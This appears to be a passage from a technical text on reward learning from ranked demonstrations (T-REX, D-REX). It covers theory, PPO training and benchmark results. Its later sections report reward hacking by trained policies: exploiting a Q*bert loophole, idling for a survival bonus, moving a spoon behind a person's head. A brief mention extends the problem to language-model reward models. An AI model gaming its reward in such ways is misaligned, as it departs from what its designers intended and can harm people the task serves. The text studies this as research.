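The error should be smaller if the data rule out more of the wrong rewards, and Brown and colleagues argue that rankings do this better than demonstrations alone. Their Proposition 1 uses a task with one decision and three possible outcomes. For the robot, these could be reaching the dock, waiting on the floor beside it, and falling downstairs. An expert always goes to the dock. A reward of 1 for the dock and 0 for the other outcomes makes the expert optimal, but waiting and falling get the same reward. If someone later blocked the dock, the robot would have no reason to avoid the stairs. With a ranking of all three outcomes, the reward for waiting must be higher than the reward for falling, although a difference of 0.001 would be enough.

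When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weight vectors that satisfy one comparison, $w \cdot [\mu(\tau_j) - \mu(\tau_i)] > 0$, form a *half-space*, the set of points on one side of a plane through the origin. Several comparisons leave only the weights in the intersection of their half-spaces. Brown and colleagues limit the length of the weight vectors so that this region has a finite volume, which they call the *reward ambiguity*.

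They prove in Proposition 2 that a total ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only the optimal policy. Knowing the optimal policy gives one constraint for every other policy, which is that the optimal one is at least as good. A total ranking includes all of these constraints and adds comparisons among the other policies, and additional constraints can't enlarge the region of possible rewards.

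This doesn't show that T-REX's data are more informative than an expert's demonstrations. A total ranking has the optimal policy at the top, whereas T-REX ranks a dozen flawed attempts and may have no optimal one to rank. Partial rankings can leave far more ambiguity about the reward, which would explain why, in small grid worlds, Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations did much better than the ranking method with two random ones.

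Corollary 1 estimates how many comparisons are needed. If each random comparison halves the set of wrong rewards, the number that removes $x$ per cent of them is

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right).$$

Removing 99% takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, so seven comparisons should suffice. Ten should remove 99.9%.

### Why real rankings remove less

The halving rule is optimistic even for random comparisons. Its derivation assumes that every wrong reward is equally easy to eliminate, but a comparison is less likely to eliminate a reward that is close to the true one.

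With two features, each candidate reward can be drawn as an arrow on a clock face. If the true reward points to 12 and the comparisons have random directions, one comparison eliminates an arrow pointing to 6 with certainty, an arrow pointing to 3 half the time, and an arrow pointing to 1 only one time in six. An arrow at an angle of $\theta$ degrees from the true reward survives $k$ comparisons with probability $(1 - \theta/180)^k$, and averaging over all the angles gives

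$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^k \, du = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Seven comparisons therefore leave an eighth of the candidates on average, whereas Corollary 1 predicts less than 1%. Removing 99% takes 99 comparisons. With more features, the average fraction left gets closer to the one given by the halving rule but never falls below it.

The comparisons in a real ranking aren't random or independent. If each of T-REX's 66 pairs halved the set of possible reward functions, less than one part in $10^{19}$ would remain, but the 11 adjacent pairs imply the other 55, which therefore eliminate nothing more. Similarly, D-REX's 4,000 ranked pairs for each Atari game follow from the 1,600 pairs at neighbouring noise levels.

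Even the 11 adjacent comparisons may be redundant. In the example with distance and survival, every pair of demonstrations differed in the same direction, so all the comparisons gave the same constraint. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice, and they use noise to produce variety. The noisy runs probably differ mainly in how much the clone's skill has degraded, which leaves other directions poorly tested. Corollary 1 also assumes that the comparisons are correct. If a noisier run happens to earn more than a less noisy one, their ranking is wrong, and strictly enforcing it would rule out the true reward.

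T-REX's snippets add new directions because two snippets can differ in ways that the full trajectories do not. However, the snippets' labels are noisier.

Finally, the risk can be large even when the volume, the share of wrong rewards that remain, is small, because the harm depends on how far RL can push the features that those rewards value. Suppose only distance matters, but the learned reward gives distance a weight of 1 and survival time a weight of 0.01. The true and learned weight vectors are less than one degree apart, so very few comparisons could distinguish them. Yet a policy that idled for 10,000 steps would earn a learned return of 100, while one that travelled 10 units in 50 steps would earn 10.5.

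### Low average error can hide large mistakes

Training and testing on recorded data measure the *average* error, which is usually much smaller than the largest. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error over the data distribution guarantees low regret. But it also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

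Both results can hold because a small average error allows a large error in a rare state. If the average error is $\eta$ and a state makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error in that state can be as large as $\eta/p$. With an average error of 0.01, a state that makes up 1% of the data could have an error of 1, the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.01 in a state that accounts for one observation in 10,000, the average error would have to be below $10^{-6}$. If a state never occurs in the data, even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error there.

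Optimisation makes this worse because it moves the policy towards states where the reward is too high. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example with a language model that usually produces a good output but occasionally produces one of many bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the learned reward mistakenly prefers the bad ones. If 1% of outputs are bad and the learned reward gives each of them +1, the average error is only 0.02. Training against this reward with strength $\beta$ changes the share of bad outputs to

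$$\frac{0.01\,e^{\beta}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{\beta}}.$$

The share was about 3% at $\beta = 1$, 60% at $\beta = 5$ and over 99% at $\beta = 10$. The learned reward was the same at all three values of $\beta$ and remained accurate on the original outputs.

Checking additional typical outputs is an inefficient way to find such errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove bounds for a reward that is corrected only on the outputs people have labelled. With 1,000 different bad outputs and $\beta = 10$, their bounds imply that after 186,000 labels on typical outputs, the trained model would still, with 95% probability, produce bad outputs at least 73% of the time. About 20,000 labels would be enough if they were chosen from outputs that could become common when training against some similar reward. A neural network generalises from its labels, so it may need fewer, but it may also extend a mistake to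 unlabelled outputs.

Retraining the reward model can compensate for some of this distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs becomes an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so more data of the same kind may not correct it. The paper's method periodically refits the model, giving more weight to recorded outputs that the current policy is more likely to produce. It can't help with behaviour absent from the recordings, because there are no outputs to reweight.

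### Distrusting what the comparisons don't cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the same Bradley-Terry fit that T-REX uses, assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only in directions that the comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions where a policy maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Such failures can occur when the data barely cover some options. If people compare a bad option once and prefer it by mistake, the policy may choose it every time, and further comparisons among the other options won't correct the error.

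Their remedy is *pessimism*. Instead of using only the best-fitting weights, the program considers a set $W$ of weights that fit the comparisons almost as well, and judges each policy by the least favourable of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{w \in W} \; w \cdot \left[\mu(\pi) - v\right].$$

Here $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. Under this rule, a policy loses little if its features differ from $v$ only in directions that the comparisons cover, and a lot if they differ in any other direction. With enough coverage, the loss in the four-action example shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

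This rule permits some extrapolation. Suppose the robot's demonstrations had five, three and one knocks, and none included a fall downstairs. The comparisons then test the weight on knocks but not the weight on falls, and a crossing without knocks lies only slightly beyond the data. A pessimistic learner could therefore aim for such a crossing while staying away from the stairs.

A pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy, not just the best one, whose features the comparisons cover well. It is therefore guaranteed to beat the demonstrator only if the comparisons cover some policy that is clearly better. Unlike the largest reward error in the D-REX theorem, this coverage can be calculated from the data for any given policy. But if the features leave out something that matters, such as how close the robot comes to the stairs, the calculation won't show when a policy does something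 the comparisons don't cover. Zhu and colleagues point out that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a full neural network, so practical methods approximate it, for example by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

### Using bounds on the demonstrators' shortfall

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* obtains guarantees from different information. Instead of ranking the demonstrators, someone states an upper bound on how far each one falls short of the best policy. The method then keeps every reward under which all the stated bounds hold. If $d_k$ is demonstrator $k$'s occupancy measure and $\epsilon_k$ is the stated bound, a reward $r$ remains possible only if

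$$\max_{d} \; r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $d$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. These conditions can be written as linear constraints, so standard software can search the remaining set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and if the bounds are correct, it never removes the true reward.

The paper proves two results about how closely the remaining rewards agree with the best policy. The first requires some weighted mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost like the best policy and to have a small stated shortfall. The second requires that, for every reward that makes the best policy look clearly bad, at least one demonstrator's bound rules that reward out. No demonstrator has to be near-optimal for this, but the bounds must be nearly exact. For example, two drivers who each know a different half of the room could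 together provide enough information, but someone would have to state quite precisely how badly each drives overall.

That requirement is hard to meet because a person often can't say how good the best possible crossing would be, even when they can tell which of two crossings was better. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones, which rule out little, and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. Bounds that are too tight can exclude the true reward.

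As in classical IRL, the constraints allow a reward that is the same everywhere. The method excludes it by choosing the allowed reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. This resembles D-REX's assumption that the demonstrator is better than random. The paper also shows how to include comparisons with a known margin, such as one demonstrator beating another by at least 0.1. These margins add up along a chain of comparisons.

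The experiments tested the second result in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could teleport the agent. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. A ranking method reportedly did worse than both, but the paper gives no figures for it.

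This measure shows whether the best policy scores well under the learned reward, but not whether RL would find that policy. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, so the results are informative only because the selection rule excludes such rewards. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a language model to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model scored the correct sequence above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The researchers did not train a policy on those scores.

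## Training a policy on the learned reward, and the results

Nobody can check the conditions of the D-REX theorem without the true reward, so the evidence for ranking-based methods comes from experiments. T-REX and D-REX both beat the best demonstration on most of their benchmark tasks. However, most of the demonstrators were weak, and in some games an agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat the demonstrators.

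### How PPO changes a policy

Both methods use PPO, the same algorithm that produced most of their demonstrations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to learn several times from each batch of experience without changing the policy too abruptly. The policy first acts in the environment for a while. The program then estimates the *advantage* $A$ of each action, which is how much more reward followed it than usually follows from that state. Training makes actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less probable. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

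$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\right),$$

where the clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 12% increases $\rho A$ from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 15% would increase $\rho A$ to 3, but the clipped value stays at 2.4, so going beyond 12% has no further benefit until PPO collects new experience. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

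Clipping limits each update relative to the previous policy, but many small updates can add up to a large change. If an action starts with a probability of 1%, 13 updates that each raise it by a fifth will take it past 10%. Nothing in this step keeps the policy close to the demonstrations, which affect it only through the fixed reward. That reward has to extrapolate once the policy reaches new kinds of states.

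### Squashed rewards and a hand-written penalty

The ranking loss doesn't determine the scale of the reward, so Brown and colleagues rescaled it before training. In the Atari games, they passed each reward $x$ through the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Passing each step's reward through a sigmoid can change the order of total rewards as well as their scale. Two steps with rewards of 10 and −2 total 8, while two steps with rewards of 1 each total 2. After the sigmoid, the totals are 1.12 and 1.46, which reverses their order. PPO may therefore maximise a reward that no longer fits the ranking.

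Squashing also makes every reward positive. A reward of −3 per step encourages an agent to end the episode, but squashing turns it into about 0.05, which encourages the agent to continue. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this effect survival bias. This bias usually helps in Atari games, where a longer game offers more chances to score. It could harm the wheeled robot's performance if each episode ended at the dock, because the robot could collect more reward by circling beside the dock than by entering it.

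For the simulated robots in the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues added the simulator's standard control penalty, which discourages large forces at the joints, to the learned reward. They describe the penalty as a common safety prior in robotics, and they found that a policy trained on it alone did not move forward. The goal therefore came from the ranking, but designers wrote part of the reward by hand.

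PPO then trained a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames in each Atari game, or about 230 hours of play at 60 frames per second. D-REX trained its robot policies for a million steps.

### Robots that travelled further

The table shows how far the robots in the T-REX experiments travelled. The stages are overlapping sets of demonstrations, with better attempts in the later ones. BCO, or behavioural cloning from observation, infers the demonstrator's actions from changes in state and copies them. The last column shows the distance for PPO trained on the true reward.

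| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
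| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. The figures are fairly reliable because each averages 25 attempts by five separately trained policies. In two of the three Hopper stages, T-REX travelled nearly as far as PPO trained on the true reward. But GAIL also beat the best demonstration in every Hopper stage, so those demonstrations were easy to beat.

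In stage 1 of Ant, T-REX tripled the best demonstration's distance but still covered less than 3% of what was possible. In stage 2, it covered a distance of only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a weaker correlation between learned and true returns in Ant. BCO, which copied the best demonstration, covered about half of its distance, so imitation was safer when the learned reward was poor.

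Pictures of HalfCheetah show that the trained policies moved much like the demonstrations, but faster. The stage 1 demonstrations crawled, and so did the policy trained on their ranking. In stage 2, the policy's gait resembled that of the best demonstration but was faster and somewhat steadier. In stage 3, the gait was close to optimal.

PPO never saw the demonstrations, so it could not have copied the crawling directly. The fitted reward may have favoured crawling postures as well as speed, because the highest-ranked attempts had both. Crawling may also be the easiest gait for PPO to find, since PPO learned to crawl first when it produced the demonstrations. Either way, the policy stayed close to the demonstrated behaviour, though no rule required it to. This also limited its performance, as the stage 1 policy covered less than a quarter of the distance PPO reached with the true reward.

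### T-REX in eight Atari games

The Atari results include the largest gains and the most complete failure. The last column of the table gives the score of the best expert demonstration from Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, as reported in the T-REX paper, to show how weak T-REX's demonstrators were.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Best expert demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
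| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 79 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 101,120 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | – |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high in four. With the crowd workers' faulty rankings, it still beat the best demonstration in five games. It also beat the expert in Breakout, but its score in Seaquest was less than 1% of the expert's. In Pong it lost by two points on average, compared with six for the best demonstration.

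T-REX's demonstrators were weak because they were only partly trained PPO agents, so more PPO training on a roughly correct reward could be expected to improve on them. People who play badly may instead have fixed habits or misunderstand the game, and more practice might not correct either problem.

Each score is also the average for the best of three trained policies. If scores are normally distributed across training runs, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Brown and colleagues used the true score to pick the best policy. Someone with only a ranking couldn't do that and might deploy one of the other two.

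### Demonstrations by human novices

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of people's games. For each of five games, they chose 12 recordings with different scores and ranked them by score. T-REX beat the best human attempt in three games:

| Game | Average human | Best human | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
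| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |

These results are again the best of three training runs. In Space Invaders, T-REX did about as well with human demonstrations as with those from PPO, so human play is not always harder to learn from. Brown and colleagues note that both failures came in games where the player must navigate a maze while balancing several aims. In Hero, a similar game, the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies.

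Crowley and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes partly from comparing different parts of a long game. T-REX labels one of two snippets as better even when they involve different subtasks, such as looking for a key and avoiding an enemy, and it may be unclear which is better.

### D-REX without human rankings

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The figures in the table, like T-REX's Atari scores, are for the best of three training runs. Brown and colleagues also trained PPO on the Atari games with a reward of 1 for every step, regardless of what happened, and the last column shows those results.

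| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
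| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The robot results were uneven. In Hopper, the standard deviation across attempts was 1,574, so the policy probably did worse than the demonstrator in some of them. SSRR later achieved higher scores than D-REX on simulated robots.

In the Atari games, D-REX's policies were more consistent. Even the worst of 20 attempts beat the best demonstration in five of the seven games, including Beam Rider, where it scored 2,916 points, and Enduro, where it scored 152. In Pong, the worst attempt lost by the maximum of 21 points. Brown and colleagues describe the policies as safer than the demonstrator in six games because their worst scores were higher. This measures safety only by game score, so it doesn't show whether a policy avoids behaviour that a person would object to but that doesn't affect the score.

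The paper reports an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration in the Atari games, excluding Q\*bert because D-REX exploited a known loophole there. That average includes a change of −168% in Pong, where percentage changes mean little because scores can be negative. Gains in the other five games ranged from 11% in Seaquest to 226% in Beam Rider.

### A reward for staying alive

D-REX's squashed rewards are always positive, so D-REX might only be rewarding longer games. To rule this out, Brown and colleagues compared it with a constant reward, which contains no information about the demonstrations. Policies trained on the constant reward still outscored the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and they outscored D-REX in Pong.

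In those three games, outperforming the demonstrator is therefore not enough to show that a method has inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Training on the constant reward achieved about two thirds of D-REX's gain over the best demonstration in Beam Rider, three quarters in Q\*bert and just over a quarter in Breakout. It also scored 5,584 points in Beam Rider, well above the 3,336 that T-REX scored after the same amount of training. D-REX's reward did improve on the constant reward in these games, but it is hard to say by how much because only the best of three runs was reported.

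Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence for D-REX because doing nothing can prolong an episode indefinitely in both games. The constant reward led to scores of 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX beat the best demonstration in both. In Seaquest, D-REX's reward network gave its lowest reward to a moment just before a shark hit the submarine, so it had learned to assign low reward to danger.

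Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because D-REX also learned from idle runs, which its designers ranked last. Without these runs, they found, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and PPO sometimes waited at the start screen to collect it. Ranking the idle runs last therefore penalises the same behaviour that makes the constant reward fail in Enduro and Seaquest. A fairer comparison would also penalise the constant-reward agent for idling. That penalty alone seems unlikely to teach an agent to overtake cars, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

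The comparison also does not show that the demonstrators were not trying to survive. Noisy play tends to end sooner in many games, so D-REX could learn from its ranking that survival is good, and a player who wants a high score would agree. But these games reward survival whether or not a method has inferred that it is a goal.

Researchers can separate the two by using tasks where surviving longer sometimes lowers the return. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, includes a simple task where the agent can either continue to the time limit or end the episode early. One version gives a reward of +1 per step and the other gives −1. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second, so it can't pass both. D-REX's benchmarks included no task where ending an episode early was the right choice. The comparison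 would also have been useful for Hopper, where the return depends mostly on staying upright.

*TROFI* provides further evidence that a T-REX reward can contain more than a survival bonus. Its policies learned from fixed recordings of simulated robots, with an extra training term that kept their actions close to the recorded ones. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, these were the averages over 12 datasets and five training runs:

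| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 48.6 |
| Constant reward | 36.4 |
| T-REX reward, all trajectories ranked | 80.0 |
| True reward | 82.7 |

The paper's main results are slightly higher, averaging 84.8, because they use the number of ranked trajectories that gave the best true score on each dataset. Half of the datasets also included expert attempts, so performing well required less extrapolation beyond the data than in the original T-REX experiments.

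### An independent comparison

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, tested T-REX as a baseline for their own method and got worse results. They used 100 demonstrations per task, mostly suboptimal attempts by PPO agents, and averaged three training runs instead of choosing the best. They also tried a version of T-REX whose reward was a weighted sum of features they supplied, such as the speed and angle of a spacecraft.

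| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with supplied features | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 70 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 | 164 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 671 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,283 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 | 526 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 | −75 |

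With PPO's demonstrations, standard T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of five tasks, but it beat the best demonstration only in cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Cart-pole's true reward is 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a reward for staying alive would be perfect. Supplying the features improved the results considerably in lunar lander, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which suggests that standard T-REX had trouble using the ranking to learn which features mattered.

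T-REX did worst with the human demonstrations. Non-experts landing the spacecraft with a game controller averaged 173 points, while T-REX's policy averaged −569, below the worst human attempt of −419. One version of Shah and colleagues' own method scored 193, so the demonstrations contained enough information to match the players.

These results don't directly contradict the original ones. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the best demonstrations were much further above the average than in the T-REX experiments, which made them harder to beat. They also did little tuning for individual tasks, and T-REX may need more tuning than their own method does. But someone applying T-REX to a new task would have no true score to tune it with, so Shah and colleagues' results may be closer to what that person should expect.

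Shah and colleagues also checked whether the demonstrator would find policies acceptable in ways the score doesn't measure. They calculated how often a policy did at least as well as a demonstration on every supplied feature, then divided this by how often one demonstration did at least as well as another. A value of 1 means the policy met this standard as often as the demonstrator did. T-REX's value was 0.04 in cart-pole and 0.00 in the other four tasks.

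In cart-pole, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly, but its cart moved from side to side far more than the demonstrator's. The score counts only how long the pole stays up, so it doesn't reflect this extra movement, which the demonstrator might find unacceptable.

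## How policies exploit the learned reward

Some policies depart further from the demonstrator's intentions than T-REX's cart-pole policy did, earning high learned rewards by doing something the demonstrator was never trying to do. Researchers call this reward hacking. The original T-REX and D-REX experiments produced several examples, and in one game the true score rose along with the learned reward.

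### Exploits in the Atari games

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while being chased by a snake called Coily. When Brown and colleagues examined T-REX's high-scoring policy, they found that PPO had learned a repeatable way to score by luring Coily off the edge of the pyramid. No demonstration showed this trick. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game that allows a nearly unlimited score. The D-REX paper doesn't describe the loophole, so it is unclear whether it is the same trick.

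The game score is the true reward in these experiments, and judged by score, T-REX did what it is meant to do, which is find a better strategy than its demonstrators had. A designer who wanted the agent to complete pyramids would call the same behaviour a hack. But it would be exploiting the game score, so an agent trained directly on the score could learn it too.

The learned reward doesn't explain much of the policy's high score on Q\*bert. Its predictions extrapolated poorly, and Brown and colleagues were surprised that the policy did so well. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also scored highly, without any information about what the players were trying to do.

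T-REX failed more clearly on Pong. Brown and colleagues report that it overfitted to its poor demonstrations and learned a reward that favoured long games that neither side won or lost by much. Pong's rules may explain this. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and all 12 demonstrations were losses. A 21–0 loss lasts 21 points, while the best demonstration, a loss by six, lasted 36, so among losses a longer game means a better result. The pattern reverses for wins, since a 21–0 win also lasts only 21 points. A reward for prolonging the game could fit the whole ranking, yet it would favour a nearly even result over a decisive win.

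The D-REX agents that waited at the start screen used an even simpler exploit, collecting a small bonus for staying alive. A small reward per step can add up to more than a larger one that soon stops. Suppose that waiting earns 0.2 per step, playing earns 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting forever is worth 20, while playing and losing after 50 steps is worth slightly less, about 19.7. Lasting 500 steps would be worth almost 50, but an agent that settles on waiting never practises enough to last that long.

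Brown and colleagues removed this incentive by placing the idle runs at the bottom of the ranking, four runs of 500 steps for each game. A reward that fits this ranking has to score idling below even random play, so the policy no longer gains by waiting. The fix takes little work, but it rules out only this exploit. D-REX's Pong ranking also included idle runs, and its policy still lost by more than nine points on average. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations, and there the added runs would lead the learned reward to score it too low.

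### Accurate on test pairs, poor when optimised

Each of these cases has several possible causes, including too few demonstrations and quirks of the game. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) tested whether the problem would persist under much more favourable conditions. It used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm.

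Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, then ran it with six levels of random noise, from none to completely random. D-REX makes its ranking the same way, but starts from a clone of a flawed demonstrator. The data therefore included expert behaviour, so the reward network didn't need to extrapolate to recognise it. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories, almost 800 times as many as T-REX's 66. They used the true reward to label every pair correctly and gave the network all the information that the true reward depends on.

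The networks did well on 1,770 test pairs from 60 new trajectories. Tien and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards for a million steps, and others on the true reward for comparison. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last two columns give each kind of policy's score under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
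|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues call this combination of high test accuracy and poor behaviour after optimisation *reward misidentification*. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward had an average true return of −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward, even though the result looks like a partial success.

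The last two columns show that, in all three tasks, the policy trained on the true reward earned a lower learned return than the policy trained on the learned reward. If RL had failed to find good behaviour because of weak optimisation, the policy trained on the true reward would have earned the higher learned return. RL had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and a better algorithm would have been even less likely to produce the behaviour the researchers wanted.

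On HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, by contrast, the learned reward was higher for the better policy, but RL failed to find that policy. The policy trained on the true reward earned a learned return of 816, compared with 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. T-REX's success on HalfCheetah may therefore be weak evidence about tasks whose rewards combine several conditions.

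More training data did not reliably improve the policies. When Tien and colleagues increased the Reacher data from 780 pairs to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 and success from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13 to −43. In Feeding, the same increase raised success from 6% to 60%. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test pairs came from the same noisy expert as the training pairs, and that expert never behaved as the trained policies did.

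### What the networks learned instead

In Feeding, the network learned a reward that works only when the spoon is in front of the person's mouth. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values for positions behind it. The correct reward, $-|d|$, penalises distance in either direction, but the learned reward behaved more like $-d$. The two are identical in front of the mouth, where a spoon 20 cm away gets −20. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is still −20, but $-d$ gives +20. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, so they provided little evidence to distinguish the two. RL taught the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

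When several rewards fit the feedback equally well, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever performs best under the worst of them. This resembles the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues. In Feeding, such a cautious learner would have reason to stop at the mouth.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The network had correctly learned to rank a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it had also learned a slight positive weight on joint speed. Speed is a *distractor*, a feature that doesn't affect the true reward but was correlated with good attempts in the data. Spinning produced far higher speeds than most of the training data contained, so even this slight weight could outweigh the rest of the learned reward.

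When Tien and colleagues removed the distractor features from the network's input, performance on Reacher improved greatly, and it fell almost linearly as they added the features back. This fix requires knowing which features are irrelevant. It also did not help with Feeding, where the misused feature, distance to the mouth, is relevant to the task.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with a more controlled distractor. Its simulated user always preferred a robot to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. A standard reward network ordered 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the network usually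 chose the wrong cube. In a pushing task without images, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.7%, so networks don't always rely on the distractor.

Collecting up to 2,000 comparisons per task hardly helped the standard models. Adding a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", helped more. The method isolates the part of the network's representation of an attempt that matches the stated reason and uses that part to explain the preference. Models trained on picking and placing together reached 60% accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task without reasons and 82% with them. A program wrote the labels and reasons, so people's explanations may be less useful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a similar account of reward hacking in language models, with response length and style as the distractors.

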